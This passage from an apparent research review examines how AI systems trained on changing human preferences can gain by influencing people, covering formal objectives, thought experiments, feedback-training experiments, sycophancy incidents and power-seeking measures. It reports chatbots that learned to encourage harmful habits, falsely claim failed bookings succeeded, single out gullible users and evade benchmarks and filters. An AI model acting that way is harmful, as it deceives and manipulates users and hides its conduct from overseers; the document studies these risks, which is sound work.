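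| Myopic reward | r(t, θ_t) for the next step alone | A system that ignores the future cannot gain from shaping it | Recommenders that maximize the next click | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(t, θ*), for one chosen θ* | One self may judge better than the others | Correcting people's choices for known biases | Someone has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum | No possible self should lose by the system's existence | None | Often allows only inaction |

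Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count. Even in a one-step interaction, it favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since it judges the outcome by the preferences he has afterward.

The objectives only loosely resemble existing practice. The paper lists reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, under two of them, depending on what counts as a step. If each word fragment is a step, RLHF maximizes final reward, because the rater reads the whole answer and then judges it with preferences that may have changed along the way. If each reply is a step, RLHF is myopic, because it maximizes the rating of one reply. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system can tell people's preference states apart and that everyone's preferences change by the same rules.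 Without these assumptions, they expect training to produce an arbitrary mixture of many selves' scores, which would be a privileged reward that nobody chose.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" accepts that privileged reward works if the designer picks the right judge. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Another is the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything. No real person is ever in either state, so no one can collect ratings from these judges.

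### Serving a person's first wishes

Initial reward can favor changing someone, even though it seems the safest of the simple objectives because a later change of mind cannot raise the score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A writer called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

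Suppose that the ambitious Derek scores a step as a poet at 10, and that both versions of him score a step without poetry at 0. Encouragement takes effect one step later, and he returns to his old life and his old ambition one step after it stops. Over five steps, the totals are:

| | By Derek's initial preferences | By his preferences at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant does nothing | 0 | 0 |
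| Assistant encourages him throughout | 40 | −40 |

A system that maximizes initial reward therefore makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though living as a poet changes his preferences so that he no longer wants that life. His unhappiness does not affect the score, so encouraging him would still score 40 even if, once a poet, he rated that life at −1,000 per step.

Natural-shift reward gives the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Final reward leads to an odder plan: the assistant encourages him for four steps and stops on the fifth. He is then ambitious again when he looks back, and he gives his four miserable steps as a poet a score of 40.

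One could defend the assistant on the grounds that Derek's ambition never depended on being happy, and that people do choose vocations they know will be hard. Carroll and colleagues reply that it seems wrong to keep a person constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they no longer have. This reply is persuasive if Derek's ambition was a taste he has lost, but less so if it was a considered view about what to do with his life, and the model does not distinguish the two.

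The other danger of initial reward is preference lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would recover if the system stopped. If he recovered anyway, the system would convert him again despite his objections. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same. Similarly, if a therapy chatbot learned a client's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it could keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that applied alignment methods often rely on such static snapshots of people's preferences.

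An AI system can lock in a person's preferences without persuading them. In another thought experiment, Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The person cares about the score but also has a favorite job, and doing a job makes them like it more. At first they enjoy only delivering soups. A robot that maximizes initial reward benefits from physically blocking them from picking up an onion, even when that onion would raise the score, because they might come to enjoy working with onions and deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximizes real-time reward may instead block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions, because each soup takes three onions and so gives someone who likes handling them more to enjoy.

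### Acceptable and unacceptable results

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek, the clickbait recommender and a woman named Diana. Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She does not want to be nudged when she is tired, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and will not want it.

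They then labeled each policy by whether it strikes an acceptable balance between the person's different selves. These labels are their own judgments, and they say readers may disagree. When several policies tie, they show the least desirable one.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | bad | good | good | unclear |
| Final | bad | bad | good | unclear |
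| Initial | good if he starts natural, bad if he starts converted | bad | bad | roughly good if she starts tired, unclear if energized |
| Natural-shift | good | bad | bad | roughly good |
| Constrained real-time | good | good | good | roughly good |
| Myopic | good while he is natural, bad once converted | bad | bad while the user trusts the site | roughly good while she is tired, unclear once energized |
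| ParetoUD | good | good | good | roughly good |

Privileged reward is missing here because its results depend on which self the designer picks. For instance, picking natural Bob leads to a good policy, but picking influenced Bob leads to a bad one.

Initial reward fails on clickbait because the system keeps using the user's scores from when they trusted the site. Those scores rank clickbait above news, so the system serves clickbait even after the user has become disillusioned.

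Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a bad label, and both recommend the inactive choice in all four examples. This result reflects the examples as much as the objectives. Carroll and colleagues don't consider influence clearly good in any of the four, so a system that never did anything would get the same top marks.

ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward give different answers in an example from the paper's appendix. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career was chosen, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career. Constrained real-time reward, applied over more than one step, would forbid encouraging either because doing so would change what Taylor wants.

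### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD combines two conditions. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score that preference state θ gives to everything that happens under policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

A policy passes the first condition if no possible self rates it below inaction. The system must then choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Inaction always passes the first condition, so the system always has a policy to choose.

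Every exposure to conspiracy theories leaves natural Bob 110 points worse off by his own judgment. Any policy with even a small chance of exposing him to them therefore fails, however long the interaction lasts and however much a converted Bob would enjoy it.

ParetoUD never compares one self's scores with another's. If influenced Bob multiplied all his scores by a thousand, the same policies would pass, so neither Bob could gain by exaggerating how strongly he feels. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from the participation constraint in game theory, which a deal satisfies if no party would have done better by staying out.

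But Θ includes every preference state that any policy could bring about, including those that only manipulation would produce. Suppose the system could also offer Bob a course on checking sources. Natural Bob scores the course at 20 and inaction at 10, while influenced Bob scores them at −150 and −100. ParetoUD would forbid the course because influenced Bob prefers inaction, even though he would exist only if the system converted him. A more persuasive system could create more such selves, and each would have a veto.

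The objective also depends heavily on the no-action baseline. If Bob's feed showed him conspiracy theories by default, any change would leave influenced Bob worse off, so the only policy that would pass is to keep showing them.

ParetoUD can even recommend influence that harms the person. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and so drinks two. By his original preferences, this is an improvement from −1 to 0, but by his new ones it scores −5, partly because he now worries so much. ParetoUD still recommends frightening him, a result that Carroll and colleagues label hard to assess. Each possible self prefers drinking more to drinking less, but none of these comparisons includes the harm of becoming more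 anxious.

The same gap would let ParetoUD serve clickbait if the numbers were slightly different. In the version used for the labels above, a disillusioned user prefers news. In the earlier calculation, clickbait scores higher than news both before and after the user loses trust, so both selves would approve of constant clickbait, even though it yields less than half as much reward as news over ten steps. The harm comes from turning one self into the other, which neither self's reward function can measure.

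### Different cases with identical numbers

Diana's rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, with tired Diana in place of natural Bob and energized Diana in place of influenced Bob. Yet many people would say a system should leave Bob alone, and some of them would also say it should get Diana off the couch.

Carroll and colleagues argue from this that any general rule that takes only the DR-MDP as input must treat the two cases alike. If the right thing to do differs between them, every such rule is wrong about at least one. In a single problem that starts at random with either Bob or Diana, no objective will handle both cases correctly. They call this unidentifiability, because the correct behavior cannot be identified from the mathematical structure alone.

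The argument works only if the two intuitions differ. Someone who finds it paternalistic to nudge Diana against her present wishes can apply the same rule to both cases and intervene in neither. Carroll and colleagues take that view seriously and do not insist that the trainer should act.

The problem is manageable for single-purpose products, since the designers of a fitness app and of a news feed can choose different objectives. It is harder for a social media feed, which affects people's hobbies, travel plans and political loyalties at once. Its designers would need one objective that was right for each.

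One objection is that the model leaves too much out. Diana presumably signed up for a personal trainer, whereas Bob did not sign up to become a conspiracy theorist. A model that began a month earlier, when Diana installed the app, would include this difference. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could list and elicit everything relevant. They think it plausible that someone measuring preferences in two such cases would get very similar numbers.

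It would help in many cases if R_θ also took the next preference state as an input, R_θ(s, a, s′, θ′), because people could then express preferences about how their own preferences change. Natural Bob might subtract a further 1,000 points for becoming a conspiracy theorist, while tired Diana might add 150 for becoming energized, even though she still hates the nudge itself. The two problems would then have different reward values, so a rule could treat them differently. The man in the water example could also object to being frightened. Carroll and colleagues do not develop this extension, but they note that their existing model could represent such preferences if the state of the world also recorded the person's preferences.

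To use it, designers would have to ask people about changes they have never been through. They would also still have to choose which self should judge, because influenced Bob may be glad that he converted, and a system that can change what he wants may also be able to change how he feels about the change. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George argued in 2001 that this regress usually stops early. Most changes affect only what people want, and their views about which wants to have can serve as a standard as long as those views don't change too. That may be true for a smoker who wishes to quit. Conversion to a worldview is a harder case, because a worldview normally includes an opinion on whether it is good to hold it.

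### How to choose for a self that will change

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people who make such choices for themselves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers someone deciding whether to take a step that would change their values, such as having a child or emigrating. He argues that this person should decide as a collective of their different selves. The collective's utility is a weighted average of the selves' utilities.

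If Bob's natural self gets weight w and his influenced self gets 1 − w, each step of inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step of influence is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Leaving him alone is better if w is more than 20/31, or about 65 percent. The threshold is the same for Diana, so someone who would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana must give natural Bob more than about 65 percent of the weight and tired Diana less than that. The reward functions don't determine how much each self should count, so a designer would have to get the weights from somewhere else.

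Carroll and colleagues regard this as real progress but raise two difficulties. If the system reconsiders the weights at every step, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Bob's present scores may also already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later, so weighting them again could count the same concern twice. Averaging also requires the selves' scores to be on a common scale, which ParetoUD does not.

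Other philosophers doubt that averaging can settle the matter. Krister Bykvist holds that people should consider how each person they might become would evaluate the life that person was living. This assumes that the future selves are reliable judges, and Carroll and colleagues object that they may not be if someone has manipulated them. L. A. Paul argues that choices that change the self in this way have no rational basis, and did not find Pettigrew's answer convincing. If Paul is right about people choosing for themselves, it is unclear what an assistant choosing on their behalf could optimize.

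The closest parallel to an AI system is a nudge, an attempt by an institution to steer people's decisions. A common test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. As Pettigrew explains, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that when a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed them. Influenced Bob would approve of the influence on him, so it would easily pass the test. Pettigrew instead proposes requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens, and ParetoUD extends this idea to long interactions and to every self a person could become.

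Pettigrew's test, however, uses people's overall judgments, which give some weight to what they value at other times as well as now. Tired Diana may not feel like exercising but still think, all things considered, that the trainer should push her. Natural Bob presumably does not think that he should be pushed toward conspiracy theories. The test can therefore tell the two cases apart, but it needs information that a rating of the present moment does not provide.

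All these proposals judge a change by who approves of it, but it can also be judged by how it came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that values are naturally malleable, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The first requirement rules out converting Bob, and the second equally rules out lock-in. Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person determines the change themselves. On that view, Bob could legitimately come to believe the same theories after reading widely on his own. To apply this test, a DR-MDP would have to record how each change happened, since both routes end at the same θ.

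Self-determination does not settle every case. Alice was directing her own development when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, and again when she withdrew the instruction.

### Influence as the goal

An objective that makes a system leave everyone's preferences alone, including Bob's and Diana's, is poorly suited to tutoring or therapy. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They also cite feminist and critical race scholarship according to which people's preferences about work, risk and standing up for themselves partly reflect unequal power, so a system that preserved those preferences would not be neutral.

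Some roboticists have made influence an explicit design goal. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose robots that estimate a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and choose actions partly to improve them. The robot has two rewards, one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction. If it estimates that someone is losing trust in it, it might slow down or make its movements easier to follow, giving up some speed to regain that trust.

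Satisfaction at each moment is close to real-time reward and creates the same incentives, though few people would object to it. Tsoi and colleagues note that people judge results against their expectations, and that a robot might aim to exceed low ones. Such a robot could also gain by keeping expectations low. They acknowledge the general problem that an agent able to improve a person's state of mind can use the same means to do harm, which they call influential inseparability. They argue that designers can add safeguards only if the model represents influence explicitly. They suggest safeguards such as a limit on how quickly a robot may change someone's trust, but leave building them to later work.

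Their evidence so far shows only that people notice how well a robot moves. Students were told to steer a four-legged robot around obstacles either competently or incompetently. Observers who did not know the instruction rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instruction at 0.69. The robot was not choosing its actions to influence anyone, and the observers' beliefs changed because they largely matched how well it was moving.

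Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, study deliberate influence, such as an autonomous car edging into a lane so that the driver behind makes room. They count a change in someone's behavior as influence only if it raises the robot's long-term reward. This excludes side effects, which the DR-MDP definition includes. Earlier methods lost their effect after the first few encounters because drivers learned to speed up and block the car, so Sagheb and colleagues have the robot also model how people adapt to it. In studies with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, each lasting more than 25 interactions, this approach maintained influence better than earlier methods.

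They regard the DR-MDP as a special case in which the rules for how people change are fixed. This criticism is fair to the examples, in which Bob is as easy to convert the hundredth time as the first. But a larger θ could represent such adaptation by including his growing wariness.

These experiments mostly change how people act, and a driver who yields still wants to get home quickly. The robot's reward also stays fixed, so the question of which self should judge does not come up. But adapting is one way people defend themselves against a robot that pressures them, and a robot that anticipates how they will adapt can get around that defense. On a shared road, both sides may benefit from smoother merging. The framework also covers robots whose goals conflict with the person's, and it would still count the same result as successful influence, because its definition depends only on the robot's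 reward.

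## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Roboticists who study influence usually intend their robots to influence people. A chatbot might learn to do so without anyone intending it, because its developers train it on people's ratings. Those ratings have usually come from paid annotators, about whom the chatbot generally has no information. Developers are also interested in training on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks, which cost nothing to collect. A chatbot may have a lot of information about the user who rates it, from the conversation or from stored memories of earlier ones.

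### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) appears to be the first controlled demonstration of where such training can lead. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that behaved well in most of their tests, and had it talk to users played by a second language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. After every round, they counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

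| Task | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | To say that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
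| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem thinks about selling the pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot calls this a temporary loan and praises the plan. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar effects after training.

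Only the advice task has the same structure as Alice's or Bob's case. The chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, and the good experience that follows raises the user's ratings of later replies. But Williams and colleagues wrote the good experience into the simulation and call this setup unrealistic. In the therapy and politics tasks, the conversation ends after one reply, so the chatbot gains only by serving wishes the user already has. In the booking task, it gains from the user's false belief, which counts as a change in θ only because θ includes beliefs.

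Williams and colleagues call what they found feedback gaming. They reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. They add that the same mathematics could describe some of what they found as a change in the user's reward function.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long horizons. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and the chatbot did not become much more harmful than with one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

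### Singling out susceptible users

In the first version of the therapy task, every user rewards encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The chatbot received a short description of each user, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This policy earns the highest total rating because each group gets the responses it rewards.

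The chatbot could also use cues other than gullibility to identify susceptible users. In one version, half the users were susceptible and differed from the others only in their favorite color, and the chatbot learned to encourage the ones who liked red. When the users' descriptions were identical, it had to work out from the conversation who was susceptible. It then behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with other users.

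Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the harmful behavior. Even when all users were susceptible, training often left the chatbot's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged. When 2 percent were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. A benchmark that asks general questions is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behavior.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

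The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked well in every task. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them, for example by questioning their choice of destination. The filter often missed this, although its instructions described hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

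The main weakness of these results is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues respond that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The annotators formed false beliefs about the answers, but the study did not examine their preferences.

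### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

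OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

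Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. User approval helped justify the release, but it was a poor check on the model's training because it had also been used in that training.

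Nobody measured whether the update changed its users, and it was fully available for only a few days. The simplest explanation is that its replies suited preferences users already had, as in the therapy task.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the models' terms, this lengthens the horizon, which would help if flattery works like clickbait but could also reward the system for changing its users, as in Bob's case.

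### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user in this sense. Claude models classified the conversations, and no researcher viewed them without permission.

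| Potential harm | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. The figures are approximate. More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

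Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it. In this sample, they found no confirmed case of distorted value judgments, the category closest to a change in what someone wants. Such a change would be hard to detect in a single conversation, particularly if the person did not notice it.

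To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and less often than average to those with signs of actual harm to actions or value judgments. This is partly because expressions of regret were one of the signs the classifier used to identify actual harm.

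Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations better than average. Some had come to believe in conspiracies, and most continued to express belief rather than regret. They resemble influenced Bob, who gives high scores for more of the same. But these ratings do not show that the new beliefs raised anyone's scores, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated Claude before they adopted those beliefs, or how they would have rated a reply that challenged them.

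High ratings affect training only if the training signal reflects them. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected answers that the preference model scored highly. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the rest, so this preference model neither encouraged the behavior much nor discouraged it.

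Anthropic emphasizes that users in these conversations usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" It also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Benchmarks for sycophancy measure a model's responses rather than its effects on people. The three used in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it shares the user's stated opinions, and whether it spares the user's feelings in social dilemmas. A model's scores on these tests don't show whether it changes what its users want.

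### Trials lasting days or weeks

Experiments with real people have found effects on beliefs more often than on preferences. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews work in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while users rated those chatbots' answers as better. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a study in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task. The paper argues for measuring people's approval of an assistant separately from what they think or produce after using it.

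Several trials from 2026 come closer to measuring preferences by asking people whom they want to turn to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People generally still preferred advice from friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with others.

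The smaller gap could have arisen without any change in preferences. Each group rated its own chatbot, and a person with constant tastes may prefer a chatbot that makes them feel understood. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which fits this explanation. The trial included people who used no AI, but they did not take the weekly surveys that asked about seeking advice, so this result lacks a no-action baseline.

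In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots briefly, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A system trained only on people's immediate choices would therefore tend to become sycophantic, and any effect on their relationships would be incidental. A path-specific objective would not prevent this, because sycophancy already increases the system's reward directly.

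Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked everyone the same general question, which makes their result easier to interpret. In a trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI for talking about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human:

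| Topics | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The groups started at different levels despite random assignment. After adjusting for this, Shi and colleagues found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the impersonal one. This is good evidence that personal conversations changed a stated preference. The impersonal group is only a rough substitute for a no-action baseline, since its members also used ChatGPT every day. The final sample also excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many of them for missing tasks or surveys. These exclusions could bias the comparison if the reasons for them differed between groups.

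Two shorter experiments by the same researchers suggest why preferences shifted. Participants told either an AI or another person about an emotional experience for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. This effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. People who talked to the AI also found it much more supportive than they had expected (by 0.91 standard deviations). They may have wanted a sympathetic listener all along and learned that an AI could be one. Stigler and Becker would call this stable tastes combined with new information.

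Other results give reason for caution about how far such effects extend. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a report by Fang and colleagues, on what appears to be the same 28-day trial, that found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on the outcomes it covered. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, so this does not show that heavier use caused them.

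*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of personalization. Over five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them based on a survey, or one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. These are measures of closeness, reliance and disclosure, and people can rely more on an adviser without any change in what they want from life.

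### What a direct test would measure

Many of these experiments show θ changing if it is defined as broadly as Carroll and colleagues define it, to include beliefs and emotions. There is much less evidence of the kind of change that makes Bob's case difficult, in which a well-informed person comes to judge the same outcomes by different standards. The closest result is the shift toward AI in Shi and colleagues' trial, but that may have happened because people changed their opinion of AI's abilities.

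*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that people's goals can change considerably over months of use, but that most metrics and training methods for language models assume these goals stay fixed. Current practice is therefore poorly suited to detecting such changes.

A direct test would have people judge the same outcomes, such as recorded conversations or descriptions of how a year might go, before and after using an assistant for some months. Because the outcomes would be identical both times, any difference in the scores would come from the person and not from the assistant. Participants would also say how the assistant should treat them if they later changed their minds. These answers would fill in a table like Bob's with real people's scores. A group without the assistant would answer the same questions at the same times to provide the no-action baseline.

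The test would then have to separate changes in wants from changes in beliefs and moods. Researchers could give all participants the same accurate information before the final questions, then ask the questions again some weeks after participants had stopped using the assistant. A difference that remained after both steps would be more likely to reflect a change in basic wants than anything found in the existing trials.

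Even this would show only that an assistant changes people. To find an influence incentive, researchers would also have to know whether the changed people gave the assistant higher ratings for the same behavior, and whether an assistant trained on ratings over many months changed people more than one trained only on the rating of its next reply. Williams and colleagues did not train on real users because doing so repeatedly would be very costly and, with topics like theirs, possibly unethical. Researchers could reduce the ethical problem by studying less important preferences, such as tastes in music or food, but people may hold their political and personal commitments more firmly.

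## Counting options, and counting control over other agents

A system may be able to change what people want even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so, and that ability is a kind of power. A system that can convert Bob may also have more familiar kinds of power over him. It could block websites he wants to read, which shrinks his menu, or put a link where he is likely to click it, which affects his actions. Proposed measures of power differ in whether they count control over another agent's actions, menu or preferences.

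### The best an agent could do, averaged over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many things they might want, and someone under physical restraint has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. For an agent in state s with discount factor γ, they define

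POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward that the agent can get from s onward if R is its reward function. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't affect that reward. If the agent got a reward of r at every later step, the remaining total would be rγ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. E averages the result over reward functions drawn from a distribution D.

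In the simplest case, the agent can move in one step to any of k outcomes, each of which lasts forever. D draws the reward of each outcome independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Whatever the draw, the agent does best by going to the outcome with the highest reward and staying there, so its POWER is the expected value of the highest of k draws. All k draws are below x with probability x^k, which gives

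POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

If the outcomes are several steps away, the agent also collects rewards on the way, but these hardly matter when γ is near 1.

| Outcomes the agent can reach | POWER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

An agent with no choice still has a POWER of one half, because it gets an average reward. A second outcome adds 0.17 to its POWER, while an eleventh adds less than 0.01.

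An outcome counts fully only if the agent can stay there. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can stay in one state forever or visit a second state, but it has to return after each visit. With γ near 1, its POWER is 7/12 (about 0.58), between the values for one and two outcomes.

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The proof requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other, as when one road leads to three towns and another leads to two. Turner (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to many other decision procedures in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

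### One agent and a fixed set of goals

This definition has only one agent. Everyone else is part of the environment, and the transition probabilities describe how they respond. A guard who opens a gate for anyone who pays a bribe is modeled the same way as a coin-operated gate. POWER can therefore count control over other people, but only in the way it counts control over objects.

The same is true of control over preferences. In Bob's example, only his preferences θ can change. If the state includes θ, and D assigns a separate reward to each of its two values, the system can reach two lasting outcomes and has a POWER of 2/3. It would have the same POWER if it could only turn a lamp on and off. If the designer leaves θ out of the state, only one outcome remains, and POWER falls to 1/2 even though the system can still convert Bob.

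POWER measures what the system could still do, so the system does not gain POWER by using its control over Bob. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. Bob recovers when the system stops, so the system has about the same POWER whether or not he is converted. If the conversion were permanent, converting him would reduce the system's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, because the system could no longer leave Bob unconverted.

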